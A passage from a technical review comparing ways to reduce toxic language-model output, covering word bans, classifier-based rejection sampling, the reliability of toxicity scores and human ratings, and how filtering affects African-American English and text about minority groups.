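Most of the large drop in measured toxicity from GPT-2 to Llama 3 could come from a difference in the number of continuations sampled per prompt. For Llama 3, the paper gives this number as 5 in the results caption and 25 in the main text. The appendix also says that the program sampled each prompt five times, so 5 is almost certainly right. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, Llama 3's 38.3% over 5 continuations would become 91% over 25, above GPT-2's 88%. The true figure would be lower because prompts differ, but the published results aren't enough to conclude that Llama 3 is safer.

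The word ban also has about the same effect as before. Under the same rough conversion, the ban reduces the share of toxic continuations after toxic prompts from 9.2% to 7.5%, again about a fifth, and resampling reduces it to 6.4%, about a third. The less demanding metric explains why the ban appears to work better than it did on GPT-2, lowering toxicity probability by 15% rather than 8%.

The test used 10,000 random prompts, of which roughly 2,200 were toxic. On the toxic prompts, the 4.4-point gap between the ban and resampling is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gaps on non-toxic prompts are less than one point and could easily be noise.

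Resampling therefore improves on the ban by avoiding some of the hostile text that leads up to a listed word. But 28% of toxic prompts still produced a toxic continuation that contained no listed words.

### What a word list misses

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) measured the effect of a word ban separately for each type of toxicity. They banned the 403 words on Shutterstock's English list in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and tested it on 1,225 prompts that had led every unmodified model in the earlier study to produce highly toxic text. They generated one continuation per prompt with beam search, so each result is the share of continuations that scored at least 0.5, rather than a worst case over many samples.

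| Type of toxicity | Unmodified | Word ban | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (general score) | 61.1% | 44.5% | −27% |
| Severe toxicity | 51.1% | 31.5% | −38% |
| Sexually explicit | 36.1% | 22.8% | −37% |
| Profanity | 53.5% | 34.8% | −35% |
| Identity attack | 18.2% | 14.3% | −21% |
| Threat | 16.2% | 15.4% | −5% |

The 27% fall in the general score is close to the estimated fall of one fifth in the other two experiments. The ban worked best against sexual and obscene language, which the list contains, and had almost no effect on threats. One continuation that Schick and colleagues print repeats "I'm going to kill you" three times and scores 0.99 for threat, but none of its words belong on a list of swearwords. Adding "kill" to the list would also block ordinary uses of the word in text about murder trials, weedkiller or chess.

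Profanity fell by only about a third, although the model couldn't write any of the 403 banned words. Swearwords missing from the list, respellings and false alarms by the Perspective API could each account for part of the rest, but the paper doesn't separate them. Reading a few dozen of the texts that still score high for profanity would show which of these a longer list could fix.

Banning words also did little for chatbots. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot from Facebook, reply to 2,000 Reddit conversations. A safety classifier flagged 10.0% of the replies. Blocking the words on one list during generation lowered this to 9.1%, and blocking a list from Carnegie Mellon University lowered it to 7.9%. On 2,000 politer conversations, the classifier flagged 1.8% of replies without blocking, and blocking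 hardly changed that.

Only 1.7% of the unmodified replies to Reddit conversations contained a word from the first list, so blocking those words could hardly remove more than 1.7 of the 10 percentage points. Someone choosing a list can run the same check before building anything, by generating a few thousand texts and counting how many of those the classifier flags contain a listed word. That share is roughly the most a ban can remove. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model could still write unsafe replies using only safe words, and they did no further work on word blocking.

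C4 is a stricter test of the same idea, because its creators discarded every page that contained a listed word. Welbl and colleagues trained their model on the remaining pages. Without a prompt, its toxicity probability was 0.16, about half of GPT-2's 0.33. After toxic prompts, it was 0.87, almost the same as GPT-2's 0.88. The models differ in other ways too, but removing whole pages because of single words evidently did not prevent a model from continuing toxic text with more toxic text.

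Derogatory statements in plain language are the hardest for any word list to catch. *ToxiGen* (2022) used a large language model to generate more than 274,000 sentences about 13 minority groups, with similar numbers of toxic and harmless sentences for each group. The toxicity is mostly implicit. For example, a sentence might claim, without a slur or swearword, that people from a certain country only come to live off everyone else. In a sample, human readers thought people had written 90.5% of the machine-generated sentences. Language models can therefore write fluent abuse that no reasonable word list would block. A list could catch it only by banning the names of the groups, which would also block the harmless half of the collection.

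### What the selection classifier misses

Rejection sampling can catch a threat made of ordinary words, but only if the selection classifier recognises it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) gives a direct comparison of lists and classifiers as detectors. It ran the Shutterstock list, a classifier trained on dialogue and the Perspective API on the same 500 messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Human annotators had marked each message as safe or unsafe. The published percentages imply that 217 of the messages were unsafe, and they correspond to these counts:

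| Detector | Unsafe messages caught | Unsafe messages missed | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 15 | 202 | 1 |
| Perspective API | 75 | 142 | 16 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 107 | 110 | 45 |

The word list was almost never wrong when it flagged a message, but it missed 93% of the unsafe ones. The Perspective API, with a cut-off of 0.5, missed 65%. The dialogue classifier missed 51% but raised many more false alarms. It had learned to flag anything unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger online, which covers more than toxicity. For example, it flagged a remark about preferring whiskey to wine.

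These error rates indicate how much rejection sampling could reduce unsafe output on similar text. The Perspective API passed 65% of unsafe messages and 94% of safe ones, so keeping only the outputs it passes would divide the odds that an output is unsafe by only 0.94/0.65, or about 1.4. Using the dialogue classifier instead would divide the odds by about 1.7, and rejecting every text that contains a listed word would divide them by 1.07.

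RealToxicityPrompts is a much easier test than the provoked conversations. Many of its toxic continuations are openly abusive, and the evaluation classifier can only count toxicity it detects. The provoked conversations contain less overt abuse because Xu and colleagues, who collected them, encouraged participants to ask open questions about sensitive topics instead of swearing. Conversations with ordinary users fall somewhere between the two, so a developer should measure how much toxicity a classifier misses in text from its own product.

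Better training data reduces the misses considerably. Xu and colleagues scored classifiers with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are unsafe. Their standard classifier scored 85.0 on Wikipedia comments but only 61.0 on the provoked conversations. A larger version, trained on about 69,000 additional messages from such conversations and given the preceding turns as input, scored 80.8. Most of the gain came from the new examples, since a version without the preceding turns still scored 78.3.

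Human judges also saw the improvement. Xu and colleagues had several versions of BlenderBot write the next reply in 180 provoked conversations, then asked three people to judge each reply.

| Chatbot | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot without a filter | 55.0% |
| With an older safety classifier | 78.2% |
| With the new standard classifier | 87.2% |
| With the classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% |
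| With that classifier and a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

When the classifier flagged a reply, these chatbots changed the subject with a stock sentence proposing a random topic instead of sampling another reply. They also changed the subject when the classifier flagged the user's message. This is easier than rejection sampling on a toxic prompt, where the program must generate a new reply that continues the conversation and passes the classifier, so the percentages are probably higher than rejection sampling with the same classifiers would reach. Xu and colleagues also didn't have people judge the versions with blocked words, so their paper compares lists and classifiers only indirectly.

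Classifiers built on large language models catch far more. *Llama Guard* (2023) compared Meta's safety classifier of the same name with older tools on user prompts. The Perspective API caught 22% of the unsafe prompts and Llama Guard caught 86%, and a smaller share of Llama Guard's flags were false alarms. The comparison favours Llama Guard, because its makers wrote the categories and built the test set. Those categories include requests for help planning crimes, which can be polite and which a toxicity classifier was never meant to detect. On violence and hate, the category closest to toxicity, the Perspective API caught 34%, about the same as on the provoked chatbot conversations, and Llama Guard caught 87%.

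A model can also produce text that exploits a classifier's particular weaknesses. *ToxiGen* introduces ALICE, a generation method that searches for sentences a chosen classifier will misjudge, and reports that it worked against several publicly available classifiers. Rejection sampling doesn't search for such sentences, but it lets them through if the model writes them. *ToxiGen* also reports that training classifiers on its dataset improved their results on three sets of human-written text, so a developer can use the dataset to improve a selection classifier as well as to test one.

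Continuations that are toxic only in context can be missed during evaluation as well as during rejection sampling. Welbl and colleagues' instructions to human raters include the sentence "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses." If the prompt ends before "in nice houses", an evaluation classifier that reads only the continuation won't label it toxic.

### Human ratings and toxicity scores

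Welbl and colleagues checked their automatic results with 49 human raters. For each method, at least three raters read each of 300 continuations with its prompt and judged whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. They could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". The researchers dropped the "not sure" answers, counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0, and averaged the scores.

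After detoxification, high-scoring texts are so rare that a random sample of 300 would contain very few. The researchers therefore took 30% of each sample from texts with a combined prompt and continuation score above 0.5. They gave these texts less weight in the average so that the model would not look more toxic than it is. For example, if texts above 0.75 make up 1% of a model's output but 15% of the sample, each gets a weight of 0.01/0.15, or about 0.07.

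Human raters judged that the detoxification methods reduced toxicity, and methods with a lower average Perspective API toxicity score generally also received a lower average toxicity rating from people. Rejection sampling therefore reduces toxicity as people judge it, as well as the API's scores.

However, individual high scores became much less reliable as detoxification became stronger. People considered a smaller share of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic, and after the strongest measures most of these were false positives. One false positive, a description of a beer flavoured with fennel pollen, scored 0.90.

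This would happen even if the classifier were equally accurate on every text. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 9 harmless ones, so about 10% of the flagged texts are harmless. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts, it flags 8 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so more than half of the flagged texts are harmless. At that point, a method can lower its measured toxicity as much by avoiding harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags as by avoiding toxic ones.

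Many of the false alarms involved minority groups. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the unmodified model's continuations and in 4.1% of those with a toxicity score above 0.5. For the model trained with the strictest filter, the word appeared in 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear.

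The correlation between human ratings and Perspective API toxicity scores also fell with some methods. It was 0.49 for the unmodified model, 0.35 after rejection sampling, and 0.17 when the researchers added the strictest training-data filter. It rose to 0.59 with PPLM and was 0.49 with all three methods together. The last figure deserves little weight because that combination left only three texts in the highest score range. Surprisingly, scores from the BERT classifier that had selected the texts correlated better with human ratings, at 0.62 after rejection sampling.

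Other studies also found that the Perspective API overstates toxicity in generated text. Schick and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 continuations from GPT2-XL. The API classified 69% of them as toxic, compared with 39% for the human judges. With a detoxification method that lowers the probability of words the model associates with toxic text, the figures were 31% and 20%, a drop of about half on both measures. Gehman and colleagues compared the API with their own judgements and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 web documents but only 0.65 on 100 texts generated by GPT-2.

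Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The instructions didn't say how to rate sarcasm, news reports about violence, quotations of abuse, sexual health advice or rudeness towards Nazis. Clearer rules would probably have raised agreement. Texts of under 50 words after toxic prompts were especially difficult, with a low correlation between human ratings and Perspective API scores, and the standard 20-token continuations are even shorter.

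Toxicity scores are good enough to show that rejection sampling removes far more toxic text than a word ban. Once fewer than a few per cent of outputs score above 0.5, comparing the methods further requires human raters. The sample they rate should include low-scoring texts too, because raters who see only flagged texts can't find the veiled threats and polite insults that the classifier missed.

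## Checking what is lost in fluency and in language by and about minority groups

Suppressing toxic text can make a model's writing less fluent in general. It can also make the model stop mentioning gay people, for example, or reply badly to speakers of African-American English, even if its writing stays fluent. An average quality score can show a general decline, but it easily hides one that affects a single group.

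### What a word ban does to perplexity

In published measurements, the loss of fluency from a word ban ranges from very small to large. In their experiment on Llama 3 8B, Ahmed and colleagues scored the output with the larger Llama 3 70B. Perplexity was 14.45 without the ban and 14.50 with it. It was also 14.50 with locally constrained resampling.

In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that much more was lost with Llama 2 7B. They mainly study SASA, which fits a simple classifier to the language model's internal representations of toxic and non-toxic comments. At each step, SASA raises the logits of tokens that would keep the text on the non-toxic side, and a number β sets how strongly. Ko and colleagues also combined SASA with a ban on the 403 words of Shutterstock's English list. They used the "challenging" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts,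 which had led every unmodified model in the original study to produce toxic text.

| β | Toxicity probability, SASA | Toxicity probability, SASA and ban | Perplexity, SASA | Perplexity, SASA and ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.495 | 5.72 | 14.15 |
| 50 | 0.686 | 0.178 | 6.75 | 18.02 |
| 100 | 0.569 | 0.121 | 7.03 | 18.84 |
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.080 | 7.20 | 19.66 |

At β = 10, SASA hardly changes the model, since plain Llama 2 had a toxicity probability of 0.974 and a perplexity of 5.28. Nearly all of the rise in perplexity to 14.15 therefore comes from the ban or from an interaction between the ban and SASA. A run with the ban alone would show which.

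The prompts are a likely explanation. One of them ends with "automated voices that don't give a", and SASA completed it with the expected swearword. A ban forces the model to choose an improbable continuation instead. Random prompts, like those in the Llama 3 test, rarely lead to a listed word, so the ban seldom changes the output.

A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If the ban replaces a word that the scoring model gives a probability of 0.99 with one that it gives 0.001, the text's total loss rises by ln(0.99/0.001), or 6.9. For 20-token texts, the small rise on Llama 3 adds 0.07 to the loss per text, equivalent to one forced replacement in every 100 texts. The rise on Llama 2 adds 18, equivalent to two to three forced replacements in every text. That seems too many, even for prompts that invite swearing, although a replacement may also make the next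 several tokens improbable.

The averaging method could also matter. If the published figure is the mean of each text's perplexity, a few texts with very high perplexity can raise it sharply. For example, if nine texts averaged 5.72 and a tenth had a perplexity of 90, the mean would be 14.15.

SASA itself steers the model away from swearing, and the probability of profanity fell from 0.88 at β = 10 to 0.38 at β = 500. If the ban reduced fluency by removing swearwords that the context called for, it should raise perplexity less at β = 500. Instead, it multiplied perplexity by 2.7 at β = 500 and by 2.5 at β = 10. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the swearwords that remain at β = 500 are probably the ones the context calls for most strongly.

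The ban also reduced toxicity by a suspiciously large amount. When Schick and colleagues banned the same 403 words in GPT2-XL on the same kind of prompts, the share of toxic continuations fell by 27%. The fall at β = 10 is about three quarters, using the rough conversion from toxicity probability to a rate per continuation. The models and sampling methods differ, but a gap this large suggests that the program may have blocked more than the listed words.

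The word filter may have banned every token that occurs in a listed word, even where the token is part of a different word, which would raise perplexity for any prompt. Ko and colleagues write that they set the sampling probability of banned words to 0, which could describe either this kind of ban or one that blocks only the complete words.

Anyone running a word ban can find out which explanation applies to their program by logging each blocked token that had a probability above, say, 1%, along with the preceding text. If most of these tokens would have completed a listed word, the prompts are the cause. If many would have begun or continued harmless words, the ban is too broad.

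A higher perplexity also doesn't always mean worse writing. A chant that repeats the same obscenity is very predictable, so any polite and varied replacement will have a higher perplexity. The perplexity of the original human continuations is useful for comparison, but reading a few dozen texts is better.

### Human ratings of rejection-sampled text

For rejection sampling, Welbl and colleagues asked the people who judged toxicity to rate quality as well. The raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to whether a continuation was comprehensible, whether it was grammatical, and whether its topic and style were consistent with the prompt.

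| Method | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Strictest training-data filter | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Rejection sampling and strictest filter | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With 300 texts per method, each score has a standard error of one to two percentage points, so the one-point differences between rejection sampling and the unmodified model could easily be due to chance. Similar scores make sense because the unmodified model wrote every accepted text from beginning to end, without the mid-sentence interruptions that a word ban causes.

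These ratings are coarse, though. Almost every text already gets full marks, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Raters who judge texts one at a time also can't notice that a method keeps producing the same few safe remarks.

### Best-of-10 on African-American English prompts

Direct comparisons between two texts are more sensitive, and they did reveal a loss. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one that studied BlenderBot, tested four detoxification methods on the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. One was best-of-10, with a classifier trained on Civil Comments. The other three were DAPT, PPLM and GeDi, which steers the model with a second, smaller language model.

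The prompts came from tweets in African-American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. "He be driving", for example, means that he drives habitually. Each tweet also had a version with the same meaning in mainstream American English. The researchers took 50 tweets in each variety and used the first half of each as a prompt, from which every method generated 30 more tokens. For each example, three crowdworkers saw a prompt with two continuations, one from plain GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version, and chose the better one for toxicity, topic, fluency and style.

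Every method reduced toxicity, but crowdworkers found all of them except DAPT less fluent than plain GPT-2. The loss of fluency for best-of-10 conflicts with the ratings Welbl and colleagues collected. The procedures may explain part of the difference, since best-of-10 always picks the lowest-scoring of ten drafts, while Welbl and colleagues stopped at the first acceptable draft out of at most four. The prompts for best-of-10 were also tweets, which differ from the web pages in RealToxicityPrompts.

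Quality was even lower on the African-American English prompts, in topic, fluency and style. Topic dropped the most because the detoxified models tended to change the subject. In one pair of prompts, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and mentions being a virgin. Best-of-10 continued the mainstream version with "so I'll pass", which roughly fits, but continued the African-American English version with "in heaven and wanted to be with him".

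With only 50 prompts per variety, the share of prompts on which people prefer one method has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 10 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overall pattern, which held across the methods, than for the size of the effect on best-of-10.

Xu and colleagues also measured perplexity on human-written tweets. With GeDi at full strength, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African-American English as on mainstream English, compared with about three times as high for plain GPT-2. They reported no such figures for best-of-10, since choosing among finished drafts leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. The factor of 400 is therefore not evidence against rejection sampling.

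### Why the selection classifier rejects harmless text

Xu and colleagues trace the loss to the comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as rude. Because many abusive comments target minorities, words such as "gay" and "Muslim" also occur far more often in the toxic examples than in the rest. The classifier learns both patterns, and any method that relies on it steers text away from African-American English and from words for minority groups.

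Several studies support this account. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes 2019 work in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. In a 2022 experiment, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Another study ran a widely used scoring service on tweets by well-known American drag queens, and a significant number of their accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

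Newer classifiers are also biased against African-American English. The shutdown of the Perspective API will push many researchers towards open replacements. Ghimire (2025) tested one of these, toxic-bert, in *How AI Fails*. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African-American English as for standard American English, and its average identity hate score was 8.8 times as high.

Differences in average toxicity scores between collections of tweets can reflect content as well as dialect, because one collection may be ruder. Welbl and colleagues found that 27.9% of African-American English tweets scored above 0.5 on the Perspective API, compared with 15.4% of mainstream ones, but the tweets weren't matched for meaning. They also used tweets from both groups to prompt their unmodified model. Based on API scores, toxicity probability was 0.72 after African-American English prompts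 and 0.59 after mainstream ones. Human raters gave the continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.02. The two measures aren't equivalent, since toxicity probability counts the worst of 25 continuations, but the human ratings provide no evidence that the model responded more abusively to one group.

The selection rule determines how much such a bias affects the output. Suppose half of a model's harmless drafts mention a gay person. If a threshold passes 40% of these drafts and 80% of the others, the share of accepted drafts that mention a gay person falls from a half to a third, however many drafts the program samples. With best-of-*K*, if the classifier scores every draft that mentions a gay person as slightly more toxic than every other draft, the program returns such a draft only when all *K* drafts mention one. That happens 6% of the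 time with four drafts and 0.1% of the time with ten. A small but consistent bias can therefore remove a subject almost completely under best-of-*K*, which is a good reason to prefer a threshold.

Users can end up with a chatbot that is polite but useless to them. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's Zo, which could talk about Christianity but not about Islam. They also point out that speakers of African-American English may have to switch to mainstream English to get a sensible answer.

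### What a word list removes

A word list can affect groups unequally even though it has no classifier from which to inherit bias. The best measure of this comes from C4, a web corpus whose makers discarded every page containing a listed word. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a statistical model trained on 60 million geolocated tweets, then compared the corpus with and without the list.

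| Most likely dialect of the page | Share removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African-American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Dodge and colleagues also searched the pages for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

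A newer audit confirms the pattern but casts doubt on the dialect labels. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted 447,032 pages in African-American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%. Three native speakers then read 1,054 of the pages that the dialect model had selected. They recognised features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those it rated at 0.9 or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of musicians.

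The exact removal rates are therefore unreliable, but the direction is probably right. Deas and colleagues also used a separate program to search for 17 grammatical features of African-American English, and all of them became less frequent when the list was used. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature without the list and far less prominent with it. Word lists don't contain this construction, so the list must have removed it by removing pages that also contained swearwords or slurs. Song lyrics may explain part of the effect, since hip-hop lyrics are common among these pages and often contain listed words.

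A model under a word ban could still write "he running", but it couldn't write a realistic rap verse or quote a speaker who uses a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Dodge and colleagues note that people find one such word less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs at all, though they accept that this would be wrong for some applications, which might include a writing assistant for novelists.

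### Why average loss can hide the harm

Many papers measure language coverage as the average loss per token on human-written text about a group or in its dialect. If detoxification raises the loss more for one group than for another, the model has become worse at predicting that group's text.

Using this measure, Welbl and colleagues found that filtering the training data clearly worsened the model's predictions. The unmodified model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more on text about women. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted best. Loss also rose more on African-American English tweets than on mainstream ones, and it had already been higher before filtering, at 5.53 compared with 4.77. These results all come from models trained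 on less data, so they don't measure the effects of rejection sampling, which leaves the trained model unchanged.

For rejection sampling, average loss turns out to be a poor measure. Take the threshold procedure that accepts a failing text with a small probability ε. As derived earlier, it returns a text *x* with probability *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*)/*Z*, where *c*(*x*) is the probability of accepting *x* and *Z* is the overall acceptance rate. *Z* is at most 1, so dividing by it can't make *q*(*x*) smaller. And *c*(*x*) is at least ε. Therefore:

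*q*(*x*) ≥ ε × *p*(*x*)

Taking logarithms, changing the sign and dividing by the length *n* gives the loss per token:

−(1/*n*) ln *q*(*x*) ≤ −(1/*n*) ln *p*(*x*) − (1/*n*) ln ε

With any classifier, the procedure can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/*n*. For ε = 10^−8 and *n* = 100, this limit is 18.4/100, or 0.18.

If a classifier rejected every text about women, and a model wrote about women half the time, only about 1 in 100 million outputs would be about a woman after rejection sampling. But the loss on human-written texts about women would rise by no more than 0.18 per token, or 20% higher perplexity. The strictest training-data filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents in C4 by almost as much, 0.17, and the model trained on the filtered data could still write about women.

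The measure fails because it counts the penalty for rejection only once per text, then averages it over all the tokens. On a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.018. The limit also depends on ε, which is set arbitrarily. Raising ε to 10^−4 halves the limit, although accepting 1 in 10,000 is still close to a complete ban. With ε = 0, the loss on any rejected text is infinite.

### The measured loss gaps on BOLD

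Welbl and colleagues calculated the increase in loss per token on BOLD, a collection that includes Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. Their figures are upper limits because they left out the division by *Z*.

| Procedure | Male actors | Female actors | Asian American | African American | European American | Hispanic American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
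| Best-of-4 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Threshold 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The threshold rows use ε = 10^−8, so each rejected sentence adds 18.4 to the total loss and each accepted one adds nothing. The rejection rate can therefore be calculated from the gap in loss. If the sentences average 25 tokens, a gap of 0.30 per token is 7.5 per sentence, so the classifier rejected 7.5/18.4, or about 41% of them. A gap of 0.21 corresponds to about 29%.

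At a threshold of 0.01, the classifier would reject roughly four in ten Wikipedia sentences about actresses and Hispanic Americans, and three in ten about European Americans. Hardly any of these sentences can be toxic. The estimate depends on the assumed length, but it shows that a difference of only 0.09 in loss can correspond to a difference of 12 percentage points in how often the classifier rejects harmless text.

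The best-of-4 figures are more reassuring. Each sentence adds −3 ln *u* to the loss, where *u* is the share of the model's drafts that score worse. For ordinary drafts this averages 3, or 0.12 per token at 25 tokens, which is close to the measured values. If the classifier had ranked all sentences about one group among the most toxic tenth, the gap for that group would have been about 0.40, which evidently didn't happen for any of these groups. But BOLD is edited, mainstream English, so we can't tell from either calculation how the classifier treats dialect.

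### Checks to run

The most direct check is to generate drafts from prompts about different groups and in different dialects, have people mark the harmless ones, and compare how often the classifier accepts these. The comparison should include only harmless drafts because a group that attracts more abuse in the training data may also have more drafts that should be rejected. With 400 harmless drafts per group, a difference between 60% and 50% is nearly three times its standard error. If the system uses a fallback after four rejected drafts, a group with an acceptance rate of 0.4 would get the fallback about five times as often as a group with a rate of 0.6.

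For a word ban, the equivalent is the total probability that the program blocks at each step, averaged separately for each group of prompts.

Paired prompts are two texts that differ only in dialect or in one identity word, such as "My brother is gay" and "My brother is straight". Pairs hold the content fixed, so the relevant measure is how often the classifier rejects only one of the two. If it rejects only the African-American English version in 60 of 400 pairs and only the mainstream version in 20, chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance.

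People who speak the dialect should write the pairs, because results can differ when a program translates the text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) audited 17 reward models, which score replies by predicted human preference and often select the output in best-of-*K*. When a program had translated the texts into African-American English by rule, all 17 models gave the mainstream versions higher scores on average. On 2,365 pairs written by people, 11 of the 17 scored the African-American English versions higher, though sometimes only slightly. Speakers had rated the naturalness of such rule-based translations at only 3 out of 5, so the models may have penalised awkward writing as well as dialect. The lack of prompts for the pairs written by people may also have affected the scores.

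The audit did find that the models picked the reply people preferred about 4 percentage points less often when the texts were in African-American English. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. These texts were also rule-based translations, so a developer should repeat the test with natural texts.

Human raters should compare filtered and unfiltered continuations side by side, without knowing which is which, and judge whether each one stays on topic. Raters of prompts in a dialect should speak that dialect, but even then they will disagree about some things. In the study by Deas and colleagues, three native speakers agreed well on whether a text had features of African-American English, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa was only 0.19 for whether a text was appropriate for a language model to generate, and about zero for whether it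 reinforced stereotypes. For questions like these, the spread of answers is more informative than the average.

A method that answers every difficult prompt with the same bland sentence can do well on toxicity, perplexity and ratings of single texts. Distinct-*n* detects this lack of diversity by dividing the number of different *n*-grams in a set of texts by the total number of *n*-grams. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word phrases, three of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The measure falls as texts get longer, so the sets being compared should have the same number of texts and similar text lengths.

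The right comparison is with the unmodified model's harmless continuations of the same prompts, because including its toxic ones would count the removal of insults as a loss of diversity. Calculating distinct-*n* separately for each group of prompts shows whether the model has become repetitive about some people and not others.

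## Comparing a learned method with the baselines

A learned method needs labelled text, a training run, and often a second model that runs alongside the first. The baselines don't, so comparing a learned method with them helps show whether it is worth the extra resources. If it does no better than a word ban, it may be doing little more than avoiding swearwords. It also has no advantage over drawing a few extra samples if rejection sampling does at least as well with the same amount of computation.

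The word ban is easier to beat than rejection sampling, since it removes only about a fifth of toxic continuations. Reporting results separately for each type of toxicity makes the comparison more informative. A ban hardly affects threats, so a method that reduces threats as much as profanity must do more than avoid listed words.

### How the main learned methods work

GeDi, DExperts and reward-augmented decoding leave the main model's weights unchanged and use extra trained models to adjust its next-token probabilities.

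GeDi uses a second, smaller language model and Bayes' rule to estimate, for every possible next token, how likely the text is to be non-toxic with that token added. In the basic form, the program multiplies the main model's probability for each token by this estimate and rescales the results. Suppose the main model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.2 and "hero" 0.1, and the estimates are 0.05 and 0.95. The products are 0.01 and 0.095, so "hero" goes from half as likely as "idiot" to nearly ten times as likely.

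DExperts uses two extra models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text, and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's:

new logit = main logit + α × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

If the expert's logit for an insult is 2 lower than the anti-expert's and α is 2, the insult's logit falls by 4. This has the same effect as down-weighting with a penalty of 4, except that the penalty depends on the context. The token " nit" can therefore have a high penalty in one sentence and none in a sentence about nitrogen.

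*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) introduced RAD, which scores candidate tokens with a reward model. At each step, RAD takes the *k* most likely tokens and adds each one to the text so far. The reward model rates each result from 0 to 1, where 1 is the least toxic. A token with probability *p* and reward ρ gets a new probability proportional to *p* × *e*^(βρ). At β = 50, *e*^(βρ) is about 22,000 times larger for a token with a reward of 0.9 than for one with a reward of 0.7.

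The reward model is a copy of GPT-2 Small trained on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. It learned to predict a comment's final rating from every prefix of the comment, with longer prefixes weighted more heavily. Because it processes text from left to right, it can reuse its earlier computations and process only the new token, so the work for a text of *m* tokens grows with *k* × *m* instead of *k* × *m*².

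A large β also magnifies the reward model's errors. Einbinder and colleagues analyse the same exponential formula and prove that if the scores are off by up to η, the next-token distribution can differ from the correct one by up to tanh(βη/2), on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With score errors of up to 0.05, this bound is 0.24 at β = 10 and 0.85 at β = 50. These are worst cases, but they help explain why strong steering harms fluency.

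DetoxiGen needs only toxic training text. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained 100 artificial tokens that make a language model write toxic comments when they precede the text. The program runs the model with and without them and computes:

new probability = *p* + α × (*p* − *p*_toxic)

The method sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. With α = 5, a token with a plain probability of 0.10 and a toxic-mode probability of 0.30 is set to zero, while a token with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.09 rises to 0.15 before rescaling.

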